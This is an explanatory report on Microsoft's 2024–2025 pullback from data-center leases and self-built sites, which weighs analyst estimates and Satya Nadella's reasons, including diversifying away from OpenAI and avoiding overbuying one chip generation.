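# Microsoft's 2025 data-center slowdown and Satya Nadella's doubts about AGI claims

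## Microsoft, OpenAI and how data-center capacity is bought

Microsoft, the American software company, also runs Azure, one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, which rents out the use of its computers in data centers. Companies that do this at very large scale, including Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT. In February 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft was cancelling leases on a substantial amount of US data-center capacity (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). The same week, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' own announcements of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work) as benchmark hacking and said the real test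 was economic growth.

Together, the two events may show that Microsoft had come to expect less of AI than OpenAI did. That depends a good deal on what a company gives up when it drops a lease, and on what Microsoft owed OpenAI at the time.

### From land to first workload

Data centers are usually measured by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). One gigawatt would serve around a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presents the research group Epoch AI's database of large AI sites, compiled from satellite images and permits.

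A data-center project begins with land and a promise of electricity, and the electricity takes longer to get. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) measures the time from a developer's first request for a grid connection to the day the utility can deliver power. In 2022 that took 12 to 18 months. By 2026 the average was about four years, a figure Lovely takes from the *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* by JLL, a large property firm. A 100 MW connection in northern Virginia took seven years. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive. Because of these delays, a place in the queue for power has value even before construction begins.

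A hyperscaler can build its own data center, which means buying the land, securing the power and hiring the contractors. Or it can lease a powered, cooled building from a developer who does all of that, and install its own computers.

Leasing usually starts with a letter of intent, which reserves a site while the two sides negotiate and normally binds neither. TD Cowen calls a similar step a "statement of qualification". Walking away at this point costs little, so a large tenant can collect more letters than it will turn into leases. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) argue in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* that Microsoft did this in 2023 and early 2024, and in effect froze the market for everyone else. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its data-center estimates to investors and suppliers.

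Tenants mostly sign leases before a building is finished, in what the trade calls a pre-lease. A pre-lease is a firm commitment with a few ways out, and leaving it any other way is likely to be expensive. GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, cites JLL's finding that customers had already committed to 92% of the North American pipeline. Microsoft's pre-leases run from one to 20 years, and some depend on conditions that may not be met. They do not count as debt on the balance sheet until the lease "commences", when the tenant gains the right to use the building. BTW Media points out that even then the site may have no working computers in it.

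Building a data center takes less time than getting power to it. Lovely gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most US markets. Connect CRE, again using JLL's figures, gives 18 months for a 50 MW center, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as typical. After the roof is on, workers still have to install racks, cooling and networks. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this by default, and longer where satellite images show no cooling or power equipment. The largest campuses have taken 1 to 3.6 years to go from first earthworks to a full gigawatt.

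Building the shell and fitting it out takes about two years in total, provided the power is already there. A company that stopped signing leases in mid-2024 would therefore see little effect until the second half of 2026, and its capacity in 2025 would have depended mostly on what it ordered in 2023.

### Why a building and a chip carry different risks

Hardware makes up a little over two thirds of the cost of an AI data center, based on figures from JLL and Epoch AI. JLL forecasts that the building, with its basic power and cooling, will cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, while the tenant's AI equipment can cost as much as $25 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware.

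Nadella gave a similar share on Microsoft's July 2024 earnings call. He said more than 60% of the capital spending was "the kit", which Microsoft would buy only when it saw demand. On the same call, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said roughly half of the past year's spending had gone on land, buildings and finance leases, assets that would earn money over 15 years and beyond. The two figures do not quite match, possibly because Nadella was describing a finished data center and Hood a year in which Microsoft was putting up buildings faster than it filled them.

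The accounting for the leases Hood mentioned affects every later number. Microsoft's reported capital spending includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, but excludes operating leases, which they treat more like ordinary rent. A company can therefore take on a great deal of new space that never appears in its reported capital spending.

Data-center buildings also last much longer than the chips inside them. Microsoft spread the cost of a building over 15 years until June 2026, then lengthened the period to 25 (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) describes a complaint by the investor Michael Burry that the big cloud companies now spread the cost of computing hardware over five or six years, up from three to five in 2020. Burry argued that the longer period overstates profits, because Nvidia, the leading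 maker of AI chips, brings out a new generation every two or three years.

SemiAnalysis disagrees, having found in late 2025 that Amazon was still renting out Nvidia's V100, a chip announced in 2017. Operators who remove old chips do so mostly because newer ones earn more from the same power and floor space. Excluding its purchase price, an H100 (Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023) costs $0.30 to $0.40 an hour to run, so SemiAnalysis considers it worth keeping as long as somebody will pay more than that to rent it. An assumed life of five or six years is therefore a guess about future rental prices, and it could be too long or too short.

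Some rough arithmetic shows what the difference means for a company unsure of demand. Take Epoch AI's gigawatt. Its $14 billion of land, building and electrical plant, spread over 15 years, comes to a little over $0.9 billion a year. The $30 billion of hardware, spread over six years, comes to $5 billion a year. An empty building is a nuisance at that price. The same building full of idle chips would lose its owner nearly $6 billion a year. (The sum is crude: land does not wear out, and cooling equipment wears out sooner than walls.)

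This is why Microsoft starts buildings before it buys the chips for them. Nadella said in 2024 that the company leaves some buildings half-constructed until it needs them. When an analyst asked in July 2026 how Microsoft would protect itself against a glut, Hood replied that it would slow its purchases of processors, which are the largest cost and have a relatively short lead time. Microsoft could also change the timing of much of the construction.

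So a hyperscaler can retreat at several points without losing much cash, by letting letters of intent lapse, leaving a shell unfinished or delaying an order for chips. It does lose time, and if demand turns out stronger than expected, it may have to rejoin a longer queue for power or rent from a company that stayed in the queue. Such a pause is weak evidence that a company has given up on AI, since it would also make sense for one that was unsure when or where demand would come.

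### The partnership from 2019 to 2024

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and that the two would develop a computing platform on Azure meant to "scale to AGI". OpenAI used AGI to mean a system that could master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one person. It planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner. The partners' contract came to include an AGI clause, under which Microsoft's rights would change once OpenAI reached AGI.

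A second investment followed in 2021 and a far larger one in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft (2023) called the 2023 deal a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment." DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted that the company did not disclose the amount. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put it at ten times the 2019 sum, or about $10 billion. Microsoft could now deploy OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products. In return, it would expand its supercomputers for OpenAI's research, and Azure would run all of OpenAI's work, from training models to serving them.

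Under exclusivity, OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft supplied it with capacity, and Microsoft had to plan for demand that nobody could forecast well. Microsoft responded by leasing heavily. SemiAnalysis estimates that in the third quarter of 2023, Microsoft alone leased nearly as much capacity as all tenants in North America had leased in 2022. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, it accounted for more than 60% of new leases of ready-to-use space, and by June 2024 it held more pre-leased capacity than the four other major hyperscalers combined. These are one firm's private estimates, but the gap between Microsoft and the others is too large for ordinary error to explain.

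Microsoft was also building its own data centers at the same time. Patel and colleagues describe it acquiring tens of thousands of acres and securing gigawatts of power for future sites. The computing clusters it built for OpenAI grew quickly. SemiAnalysis believes the Iowa cluster behind GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT first launched on, drew about 19 MW. The main building in each of Microsoft's later "Fairwater" centers draws about 300 MW, and plans for the Wisconsin campus call for more than 2 GW, roughly a hundred times the Iowa figure.

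In the quarter that ended in June 2024, Microsoft spent $19 billion on capital projects, nearly all of it for cloud and AI, but still could not meet demand for its AI services. Hood said that Microsoft was "behind with some leases on AI capacity" and had signed up outside providers to help, CIO Dive reported. Press reports in 2024 described a much larger project planned by Microsoft and OpenAI, named Stargate, with a rumored price of $100 billion. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* put it at 1 to 5 GW, with a launch in 2028.

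### January 2025

On January 3, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centers in fiscal 2025, more than half of it in the United States. The figure comes from Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), an essay addressed largely to the incoming Trump administration. Microsoft names its fiscal year for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025, and January to March 2025 was its third quarter. Half the fiscal year was already over when Smith wrote, and Techzine's *Microsoft commits 80 billion to build AI datacenters* noted at the time that the commitment rested on a lot of work Microsoft had already done. The figure is therefore little evidence of what Microsoft wanted for 2026 or 2027, when a cut in leasing would show.

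Stargate returned in another form on January 21. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American AI infrastructure for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion "immediately". OpenAI's chief partner was SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. SemiAnalysis believes the original project was to have been housed at Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, but Microsoft was now one partner among several.

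At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, $100 billion would buy a little over 3 GW and $500 billion about 17 GW. But most of the money had not yet been secured. Elon Musk, who runs the rival laboratory xAI, said SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that construction had already begun. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, thought both were right to some extent, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money but the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was under construction. They regarded only that first phase, which made up part of the $100 billion, as certain. Oracle, the software and cloud company that would run the site, had broken ground there the previous May.

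The $500 billion and Microsoft's $80 billion are therefore not directly comparable. The $500 billion was a four-year goal that depended on finding investors, while the $80 billion was a budget that Microsoft had already half spent, and the company's operations had generated $119 billion in cash the year before.

Microsoft changed its contract with OpenAI on the same day. Much of the contract stayed the same through 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's models in its own products, the two companies continued to share revenue in both directions, and developers could still reach OpenAI's models only through Azure (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy Azure capacity. Microsoft's exclusivity on new capacity gave way to a right of first refusal, which meant that Microsoft had the first choice on hosting OpenAI's work and OpenAI could go to a rival if Microsoft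 could not meet the need (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft also approved OpenAI's building its own capacity, mainly for research and training.

Under the old terms, OpenAI would have been short of computing capacity if Microsoft had built less. The new terms let Microsoft turn down a project, leave Oracle or another company to pay for it, and still have access to the resulting models. OpenAI no longer needed Microsoft's agreement to expand, and it soon signed very large contracts with other companies. After this change, a fall in Microsoft's leasing could mean that Microsoft expected less demand for AI, or only that some of the demand had moved to another provider.

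## What analysts and local reports found about cancelled leases and paused sites

Microsoft confirmed a few pauses at sites it owned but declined to discuss most of the projects it had dropped or delayed, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025). Public information therefore comes mainly from two research firms, TD Cowen and SemiAnalysis, and from reporters and construction notices in the towns where Microsoft was building. Published figures for the affected capacity range from about 200 MW to more than 3.5 GW, mostly because people counted different things.

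### TD Cowen's two notes

In a note dated February 21, 2025, TD Cowen analysts Michael Elias, Cooper Belanger and Gregory Williams reported that Microsoft had cancelled US leases totaling "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two private data-center operators. The analysts work from channel checks, which are inquiries among the landlords, builders and suppliers that deal with a company. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft cancels 200MW of AI data center leases* (2025) adds that they thought Microsoft was using power and construction delays to justify the cancellations. Meta had done the same in 2022, when it cancelled leases tied to its metaverse plans. Redmond Magazine's *Analysts Warn of AI Cooling with Microsoft Cancellation of AI Datacenter Leases* (2025) describes the tactic as treating the delays as a breach of contract, which would be one of the few cheap ways to get out of a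 pre-lease.

Most of the rest of the note concerned space that Microsoft had not yet leased. Vlastelica and Purnell reported that Microsoft had let more than 1 GW of agreements on larger sites expire and had walked away from several deals of about 100 MW each. It had also stopped turning signed statements of qualification into leases. These statements usually lead to leases, and the analysts could not tell whether Microsoft was delaying the leases or abandoning them. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* adds, from the same February note, that Microsoft withdrew from contracts for at least five parcels of land.

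TD Cowen's second note, on March 26, gave a much larger figure. Heatmap's *Why Are AI Stocks Falling Again?* (2025) quoted its main finding, that over the previous six months Microsoft had walked away from more than 2 GW in the United States and Europe that was "in process to be leased". Microsoft had also deferred and cancelled existing leases in both regions in the month before the note. The analysts applied the 2 GW figure only to the pending deals, but press reports soon combined the two findings. Data Center Dynamics (2025), for example, described the 2 GW as including lease cancellations and deferrals. Based on the note's original wording, TD Cowen's only figure for signed leases was still the roughly 200 MW from February.

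*Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025) reports that TD Cowen's checks indicated Google was taking over capacity Microsoft had given up abroad, and Meta was doing the same in the United States. The data-center industry therefore cut back much less than Microsoft did. Some of the sites would no longer be available to Microsoft if it changed its mind.

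In early April, Bloomberg identified some of the projects in the article that Insurance Journal carried. People familiar with the negotiations said that Microsoft had withdrawn from talks over a site between London and Cambridge and another near Chicago. It had also held off committing to a 210 MW center in London's Docklands, about as much capacity as all the leases that TD Cowen counted as cancelled in February. In North Dakota, the developer Applied Digital had been negotiating with Microsoft over a large complex, but the talks dragged on until Microsoft's exclusive right to negotiate lapsed, and the developer turned to other tenants. Microsoft lost that site by not signing a lease rather than by cancelling one, and the same may be true of much of the 2 GW.

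Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said on the record that Microsoft had backed away from a proposal to take more of CoreWeave's capacity and that CoreWeave had found another buyer. A few weeks earlier, CoreWeave had denied that any customer had cancelled a contract. Both statements can be true because Intrator was describing a proposal rather than a contract.

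Channel checks suit this kind of finding because landlords know whether a tenant has signed, stalled or left, and suppliers know whether an order has moved. But landlords and suppliers don't see Microsoft's forecast of its own needs or know whether it has found the same capacity elsewhere. Elias and his colleagues wrote in February that they had not yet learned as much as they wanted about the reasons from their checks, and they offered oversupply as their own interpretation. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, saw the same findings as "business as usual", in part because Microsoft had never officially signed many of the leases.

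### The paused sites in Wisconsin, Ohio and North Carolina

Microsoft's pauses on its own land are easier to check than cancelled leases, because neighbors can see them and the company has to tell local governments. The best-documented pause is at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft owns about 1,900 acres and had planned to build on three sites.

Work on the first site, which covers 215 acres, never stopped. Around the start of 2025, Microsoft halted work on the other two, a 115-acre site where construction had begun and a 791-acre site where crews had started moving earth. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that it was evaluating the project's scope and "recent changes in technology", and that this would take months (*Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*, 2025). Preliminary work then restarted but stopped again in March, and this time Microsoft gave no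 reason (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Microsoft Halts Work On Future Phases of Wisconsin Data Centers*, 2025). A source familiar with the project told CBS 58 that such pauses were "not abnormal" (*Microsoft halts construction on portions of the $3.3B Mount Pleasant campus*). Microsoft's 2023 agreement with the village gave it until July 2030 to start a second phase, so the pauses did not break any promise to the village.

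The pause ended late in 2025. Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update*, a running log for neighbors, lists November 1, 2025, as the date contractors would begin foundations and steel for the second phase, which is due for completion in early 2028. By March 2026 crews were also preparing the ground for the third phase. The first data center became fully operational in June 2026, ahead of schedule according to Microsoft (2026). Work on the second phase had stopped for most of ten months, apparently without delaying the first data center.

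In April 2025 Microsoft said it would not go ahead "at this time" with three data centers in Licking County, Ohio, east of Columbus. It had announced them in October 2024 at a total cost of $1 billion. The most advanced was a $420 million building in New Albany, where construction was to start in 2025 and finish in 2027, according to ENR's *Microsoft Hits Pause Button on $1B in Data Centers in Ohio*. The other two, in Hebron and Heath, did not yet have contractors, and Microsoft said it would make the land there available for farming.

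The Ohio decision also led Microsoft to make its most general admission of a slowdown. Noelle Walsh, who runs the company's cloud operations, wrote on LinkedIn that "we are slowing or pausing some early-stage projects". O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*, noted that the company would not identify any other affected projects outside Ohio, although the Wisconsin pause was already public. The Ohio projects' total cost was a little over 1% of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend in that fiscal year alone.

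The word "pause" does not describe what happened next at the three Ohio sites very well. The contractor never left New Albany. Microsoft's *New Albany datacenter construction update* describes crews preparing the site through the summer and fall of 2025 and sowing native seed over most of it for the winter. They finished the preparation by October 2026, and Microsoft has announced only maintenance since. Microsoft also revived the two sites intended for farming, scheduling heavy grading at both from February to November 2026. Buildings are to follow at Hebron, according to Microsoft's *Hebron datacenter construction update*. At Heath, the company expected to start on an electrical substation by July, but Microsoft's *Heath datacenter construction updates* give no date for the buildings. A year and a half after the announcement, Microsoft had prepared or was preparing all three sites but had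 not put up a building on any of them. New Albany is very unlikely to meet its original date of 2027.

A third group of sites is in Catawba County, North Carolina. Construction Owners' *Microsoft Data Center Construction Restarts in North Carolina* (2026) reports that Aterio, which tracks construction by satellite, found that work at three Microsoft campuses there slowed for about seven months in 2025 and picked up at all three in early 2026. Microsoft's *Conover* construction log is roughly consistent with this for one of them, Lyle Creek. Construction began there in March 2024, and in February 2026 Microsoft announced that a contractor would begin site preparation once the weather allowed, with foundations in mid-March.

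Microsoft mostly lost time on the sites it owned, because it could return to them and did so in all three states within about a year. It did not have that option for leases that Meta or Google had taken over.

### SemiAnalysis's larger estimates

SemiAnalysis tracks individual data-center buildings using pictures of the sites and its own research on permits and power supplies. In the firm's April 2025 report, Patel and colleagues argued that investors were wrong to focus on the much-quoted 2 GW, which covered only non-binding letters of intent. They wrote that Microsoft had walked away from "significantly more" than that over two quarters, after being in talks with virtually every vendor in mid-2024, but still held about 5 GW of binding pre-leases for buildings opening between 2025 and 2028. The 200 MW of leases that TD Cowen had found cancelled would be about 4% of those pre-leases.

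The analysts thought the leasing cuts would not be important before 2027. They were more worried about a freeze on Microsoft's own construction, because it affected capacity Microsoft had expected almost immediately. They estimated that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 GW of self-build projects due to open in 2025 and 2026. Their photographs showed several US sites where crews had made slight progress on the ground but had not put up the building shells. They also reported that Microsoft had delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment.

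A photograph of bare ground is good evidence that nothing is being built but poor evidence of why, because a site waiting for a new design looks the same as one whose owner has lost interest. Patel and colleagues' research indicated that the stalled projects already had power and all the necessary approvals, so they concluded that Microsoft was holding back deliberately. Their argument is reasonable, since it addresses the most common innocent explanation, a wait for electricity. But it does not show whether Microsoft expected less demand, changed the design or chose another location.

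By November 2025 the estimate had grown to more than 3.5 GW of paused capacity that Microsoft would otherwise have built by 2028, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. They showed images of about 950 MW of it and reported more frozen sites in Virginia, Georgia, Arizona and abroad. The dropped letters of intent covered Phoenix, Chicago, the UK, the Nordic countries, Australia, Japan, India and Latin America. The full list of sites is in a data service that SemiAnalysis sells, so readers without a subscription cannot check the total. The firm also has a commercial interest in showing that it saw something the rest of Wall Street missed, a claim both reports make prominently. Public notices from Wisconsin and North Carolina support the general picture, but the exact totals come only from SemiAnalysis.

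According to the same report, Microsoft's share of all the capacity pre-leased by hyperscalers fell from over 60% at its peak to under 25%. Much of that fall came from other companies leasing more. If Microsoft's pre-leases had stayed at 5 GW, the total would have had to grow from about 8 GW to 20 GW to produce the same drop. Microsoft's share also falls when a building it has leased opens, because the lease no longer counts as a pre-lease.

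The same month, SemiAnalysis's founder, Patel, questioned Nadella in person in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Patel said that before the pause his firm had expected Microsoft to reach 12 to 13 GW by 2028, and that it now expected about 9.5 GW. The newer forecast covers Microsoft's total capacity, including the leases it kept and whatever it had signed or restarted since the pause.

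The table sets these figures side by side.

| Source and date | What was counted | Amount | Binding? | When it would have opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Cowen, February 2025 | Leases cancelled | About 200 MW | Yes | Not given |
| TD Cowen, February 2025 | Agreements on larger sites left to expire | Over 1 GW | Apparently not | Not given |
| TD Cowen, February 2025 | Deals dropped | Several of about 100 MW | Apparently not | Not given |
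| TD Cowen, March 2025 | Pending leases dropped over six months | Over 2 GW | No | Not given |
| TD Cowen, March 2025 | Existing leases deferred or cancelled in one month | No figure | Yes | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | Letters of intent dropped over two quarters | Well over 2 GW | No | 2027 or later |
| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | Pre-leases that Microsoft kept | About 5 GW | Yes | 2025 to 2028 |
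| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | Self-build projects frozen | 1.5 GW | Microsoft's own projects | 2025 and 2026 |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, November 2025 | Total capacity paused | Over 3.5 GW | Not specified | By 2028 |
| Patel, November 2025 | Fall in the forecast of Microsoft's total capacity | From 12–13 GW to about 9.5 GW | A forecast | 2028 |

Adding up just the clearest losses (0.2, 1, 2, 1.5 and 3.5 GW) greatly overstates the total. The sum is 8.2 GW, nearly as much capacity as SemiAnalysis expects Microsoft to have in total in 2028.

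Adding these figures together counts the same capacity several times. The agreements that TD Cowen reported in February as expired are probably part of the 2 GW it reported in March, and SemiAnalysis then counted many of the same agreements again. The later total of 3.5 GW presumably includes the 1.5 GW of frozen construction. The fall in the 2028 forecast largely reflects the same lost capacity.

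Counting the letters of intent also overstates what Microsoft gave up, since some would have lapsed in any year. Losing a gigawatt due in 2025 has different consequences from losing one due in 2028, which Microsoft still had time to replace.

The drop in the 2028 forecast is probably the best measure of the overall slowdown, since the forecast allows for overlaps and later additions. It fell by 2.5 to 3.5 GW, or between a fifth and a little over a quarter. The 1.5 GW of frozen self-build projects is a better measure of the shortage that Microsoft's customers might have felt in 2025 and 2026. Both figures are one firm's estimates, and they depend on what would have happened without the slowdown, which nobody can observe.

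### When the slowdown began

The news broke in February 2025, soon after events that might seem to explain it. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that performed about as well as the best American ones but needed far less computing power to train. Shares in AI and energy companies fell sharply. The interview in which Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones came out on February 19, two days before TD Cowen's first note.

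The slowdown began in 2024. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis date the freeze in new leasing to just after the second quarter of that year. TD Cowen's account is consistent with this, since its analysts described Microsoft as the most active tenant in the market in 2023 and the first half of 2024, which clearly implies that it was not afterward. The two firms may well have talked to some of the same landlords, so their accounts are not quite independent. The six months covered by TD Cowen's March note began in late September 2024. SemiAnalysis says it told its clients on December 17, 2024, that Microsoft was leaving several leasing contracts, and the first Wisconsin pause became public within about three weeks. When Patel told Nadella that the pause dated from the second half of 2024, Nadella did not dispute the date and said Patel was "rightfully pointing out the pause".

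Microsoft slowed construction later than leasing. It stopped signing leases in the summer of 2024, but that October it announced the Ohio projects, and its contractor began clearing the New Albany site the same month.

The leasing freeze also came before the contract change of January 2025, though Oracle was already building in Abilene by then. DeepSeek's model cannot have caused the freeze, which was already about six months old when the model came out. The model could still have affected later events, including the second halt in Wisconsin, the lease cancellations that TD Cowen reported in March and the April decision to shelve the Ohio projects.

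## Why Microsoft slowed down: its own account and the rival explanations

For most of 2025, Microsoft gave the same public account of the slowdown. When TD Cowen's first note made the news on February 24, a spokesperson said the company "may strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas" but would keep growing strongly everywhere. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* has the fullest version, in which the spokesperson adds that Microsoft had installed more capacity in the past year than in any previous year. Bisnow got much the same wording in March. In April, Noelle Walsh wrote on LinkedIn that Microsoft might "strategically pace our plans", as CFO Dive reported. None of these statements gives a reason for the slowdown, and a company could have issued them whether it had lost its biggest customer or was redesigning its buildings.

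On Microsoft's January 29 earnings call, more than three weeks before TD Cowen's note, an analyst asked whether the company was taking a lesser role in paying for OpenAI's training (Microsoft, 2025). Nadella replied that Microsoft was building "a pretty fungible fleet", meaning data centers that can switch between training models and serving them to users, and between customers. He also said that "you don't want to buy too much of anything at one time", because chips and software improve so quickly.

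On April 30 an analyst asked Nadella about the dropped commitments and his earlier remarks on a possible glut of AI chips. Nadella answered that for 10 to 15 years Microsoft had been adjusting what it built and leased, and that investors were now watching more closely. He said he did not want one big data center in one region when his customers were all over the world. He did not address the possible glut.

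### Nadella's answer in November 2025

The fullest account came in November, when Patel told Nadella that Microsoft had been on course to overtake Amazon in capacity by 2028 at the latest, and asked why it had let rivals take its sites. Nadella gave several reasons at once. The fungible fleet was less a reason than the goal behind the others, which were these:

- Microsoft did not want to be "a hoster for one company", with most of its business coming from OpenAI.
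- It did not want to fill gigawatts of space with one generation of chips.
- Data-residency laws, which restrict where companies may process customers' data, meant that it had to build in many countries.
- It needed a better balance between training and serving, since serving brings in the money that pays for the next round of training.

He denied that Microsoft had lost interest in new data centers. He said the company wanted to build "slightly differently", with changes to the sites' workloads, locations and timing.

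Nadella was explaining decisions made at least a year earlier, and he had an interest in making them look deliberate. His reasons and the less flattering ones outsiders have offered both need checking against what Microsoft actually dropped.

### Too much of one customer

On Friday, February 21, the "initial reaction" of TD Cowen's analysts was that Microsoft might have more capacity coming than it needed. On Monday they instead attributed the pullback to OpenAI's move to other suppliers, including Oracle, and wrote that the overall effect on demand for leased data centers was neutral, according to Vlastelica and Purnell. Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* reports that the analysts' earlier checks had indicated that the paused Wisconsin site was for OpenAI.

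In February they had emphasized OpenAI's move away from Microsoft. By late March, Babu and Lamba reported, they attributed most of the retreat from new leases to Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training.

Nadella's words support the March version. When Patel said that Microsoft had turned Oracle into a new competitor by refusing this business, Nadella did not deny refusing it. He said it made no sense to be "a hoster for one model company with limited time horizon RPO". RPO, or remaining performance obligation, is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned.

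If this explanation is right, Microsoft should have dropped large sites suited to training, kept looking for space near its other customers, and left more work for OpenAI's new suppliers. The evidence fits fairly well. TD Cowen found that Microsoft was still seeking space in markets where it already had availability zones (the data-center clusters that make up an Azure region), while demand from Oracle rose sharply, according to TipRanks. The timing also fits, since Oracle was already building in Abilene when Microsoft stopped signing leases.

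Even throughout the slowdown, Microsoft kept building its largest AI data centers, which it calls Fairwater. Each one pairs a 48 MW building for ordinary processors and storage with a two-story building that holds more than 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe the first Fairwater, in Wisconsin, and its sister in Atlanta, which the developer QTS built, both serve only OpenAI. By November 2025 Microsoft had another well under way in Atlanta. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told Patel that the Atlanta site would offer about ten times the capacity that had trained GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025. So Microsoft was still building for OpenAI on a record scale, but it declined to supply the rest of OpenAI's growth.

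Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that if Microsoft had taken all of OpenAI's contracts, OpenAI would have provided close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years. They put the return on capital at about 20% for Oracle's AI business, compared with 35% to 40% for Microsoft as a whole.

The lower return is a weak reason to refuse. If Microsoft matched every dollar of its existing capital, earning 37.5%, with a new dollar earning 20%, its average return would fall to about 29%, but its profit would rise by more than half. Any company that can raise money at well below 20% should accept that, unless the money would earn more elsewhere. SemiAnalysis doubts that the money would have earned much more in AI. It found that Microsoft's own AI business, excluding the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, earned little more than Oracle's.

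The risk that a customer stops paying is a better reason. Patel put Oracle's gross margin on this work at 35%, and his firm treats five years as the typical length of a contract. Costs therefore take $65 of every $100 of revenue. If the supplier has committed to all of those costs at the start (a simplification, since it could save some electricity), the customer must pay for about three and a quarter years before the supplier breaks even. If the customer ran out of money in the third year, the supplier would lose money unless someone else wanted the chips. With OpenAI at half of Azure's revenue, much of Microsoft's cloud business would have depended on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

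Nadella also expected any laboratory of that size to become a hyperscaler itself. Microsoft would then own buildings with decades of use left and no contract to fill them.

He did not apply the principle very strictly. By January 2026 Microsoft's backlog of contracted work had more than doubled to $625 billion, partly because of OpenAI (Fortune (2026)). Nadella and Hood had to answer concerns about how much of the backlog depended on OpenAI, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*. On the same call Nadella said of Microsoft's scarce capacity, "We don't want to maximize just one business of ours." He seems to have objected to the amount and terms of OpenAI's business, but he was still willing to take a great deal of it.

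### Too much of one generation of chips

Nadella told Patel that he had not wanted to "get stuck for four or five years of depreciation on one generation". Nvidia had begun to release new chips faster. Its coming Vera Rubin Ultra system would also need much more power per rack and very different cooling, so a data center designed for today's chips might not suit it. He asked whether it was better to build an extra 3.5 GW in 2027 or to spread it over 2027 and 2028.

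His question has a rough numerical answer, given three assumptions:

- **Cost.** A gigawatt costs $44 billion in either year, using Epoch AI's estimate.
- **Progress.** Chips bought a year later do twice as much work for the same money and the same power. On the January 2025 call, Nadella said Microsoft typically saw price-performance more than double with each hardware generation, and he spoke of a doubling every year. Extending the gain to power is an added assumption.
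- **Rent.** A gigawatt earns about $10.4 billion a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues value three-year contracts for 8,000 chips at over $500 million, or roughly $21,000 per chip per year. A 300 MW Fairwater building holds about 150,000 chips, which makes 500,000 per gigawatt.

Building all 3.5 GW in 2027 would cost $154 billion. Under the slower plan, Microsoft would build 1.75 GW in 2027. In 2028 it would need only another 0.875 GW to reach the same total computing power, because the new chips do twice as much computing per gigawatt. The slower plan would cost $115.5 billion, saving $38.5 billion.

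In return, Microsoft gives up a year's rent on 1.75 GW, or about $18 billion. At a gross margin of 35%, the lost profit would be only about $6 billion. Waiting leaves Microsoft $20 billion better off even after subtracting all of the lost rent.

Doubling every year is a generous assumption, however. If price-performance takes two years to double, the saving falls to about $23 billion. If it takes three, the saving is about $16 billion, which is less than the lost rent but still more than the lost profit.

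The example also assumes that the customers will still be there in 2028. If the 1.75 GW was for OpenAI, and OpenAI signs with Oracle for five years and nobody takes its place, Microsoft loses about $32 billion of gross profit and saves nothing by waiting, since it no longer has anyone to build for. Nadella's argument about chips therefore depends on his argument about OpenAI, because waiting works well for a company with many customers who can also wait, but badly for one trying to keep a single customer that cannot.

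There is good early evidence that chips mattered. When Microsoft paused work at Mount Pleasant ten months before the interview, it cited "recent changes in technology" to Wisconsin Public Radio, so Nadella did not invent this reason afterward.

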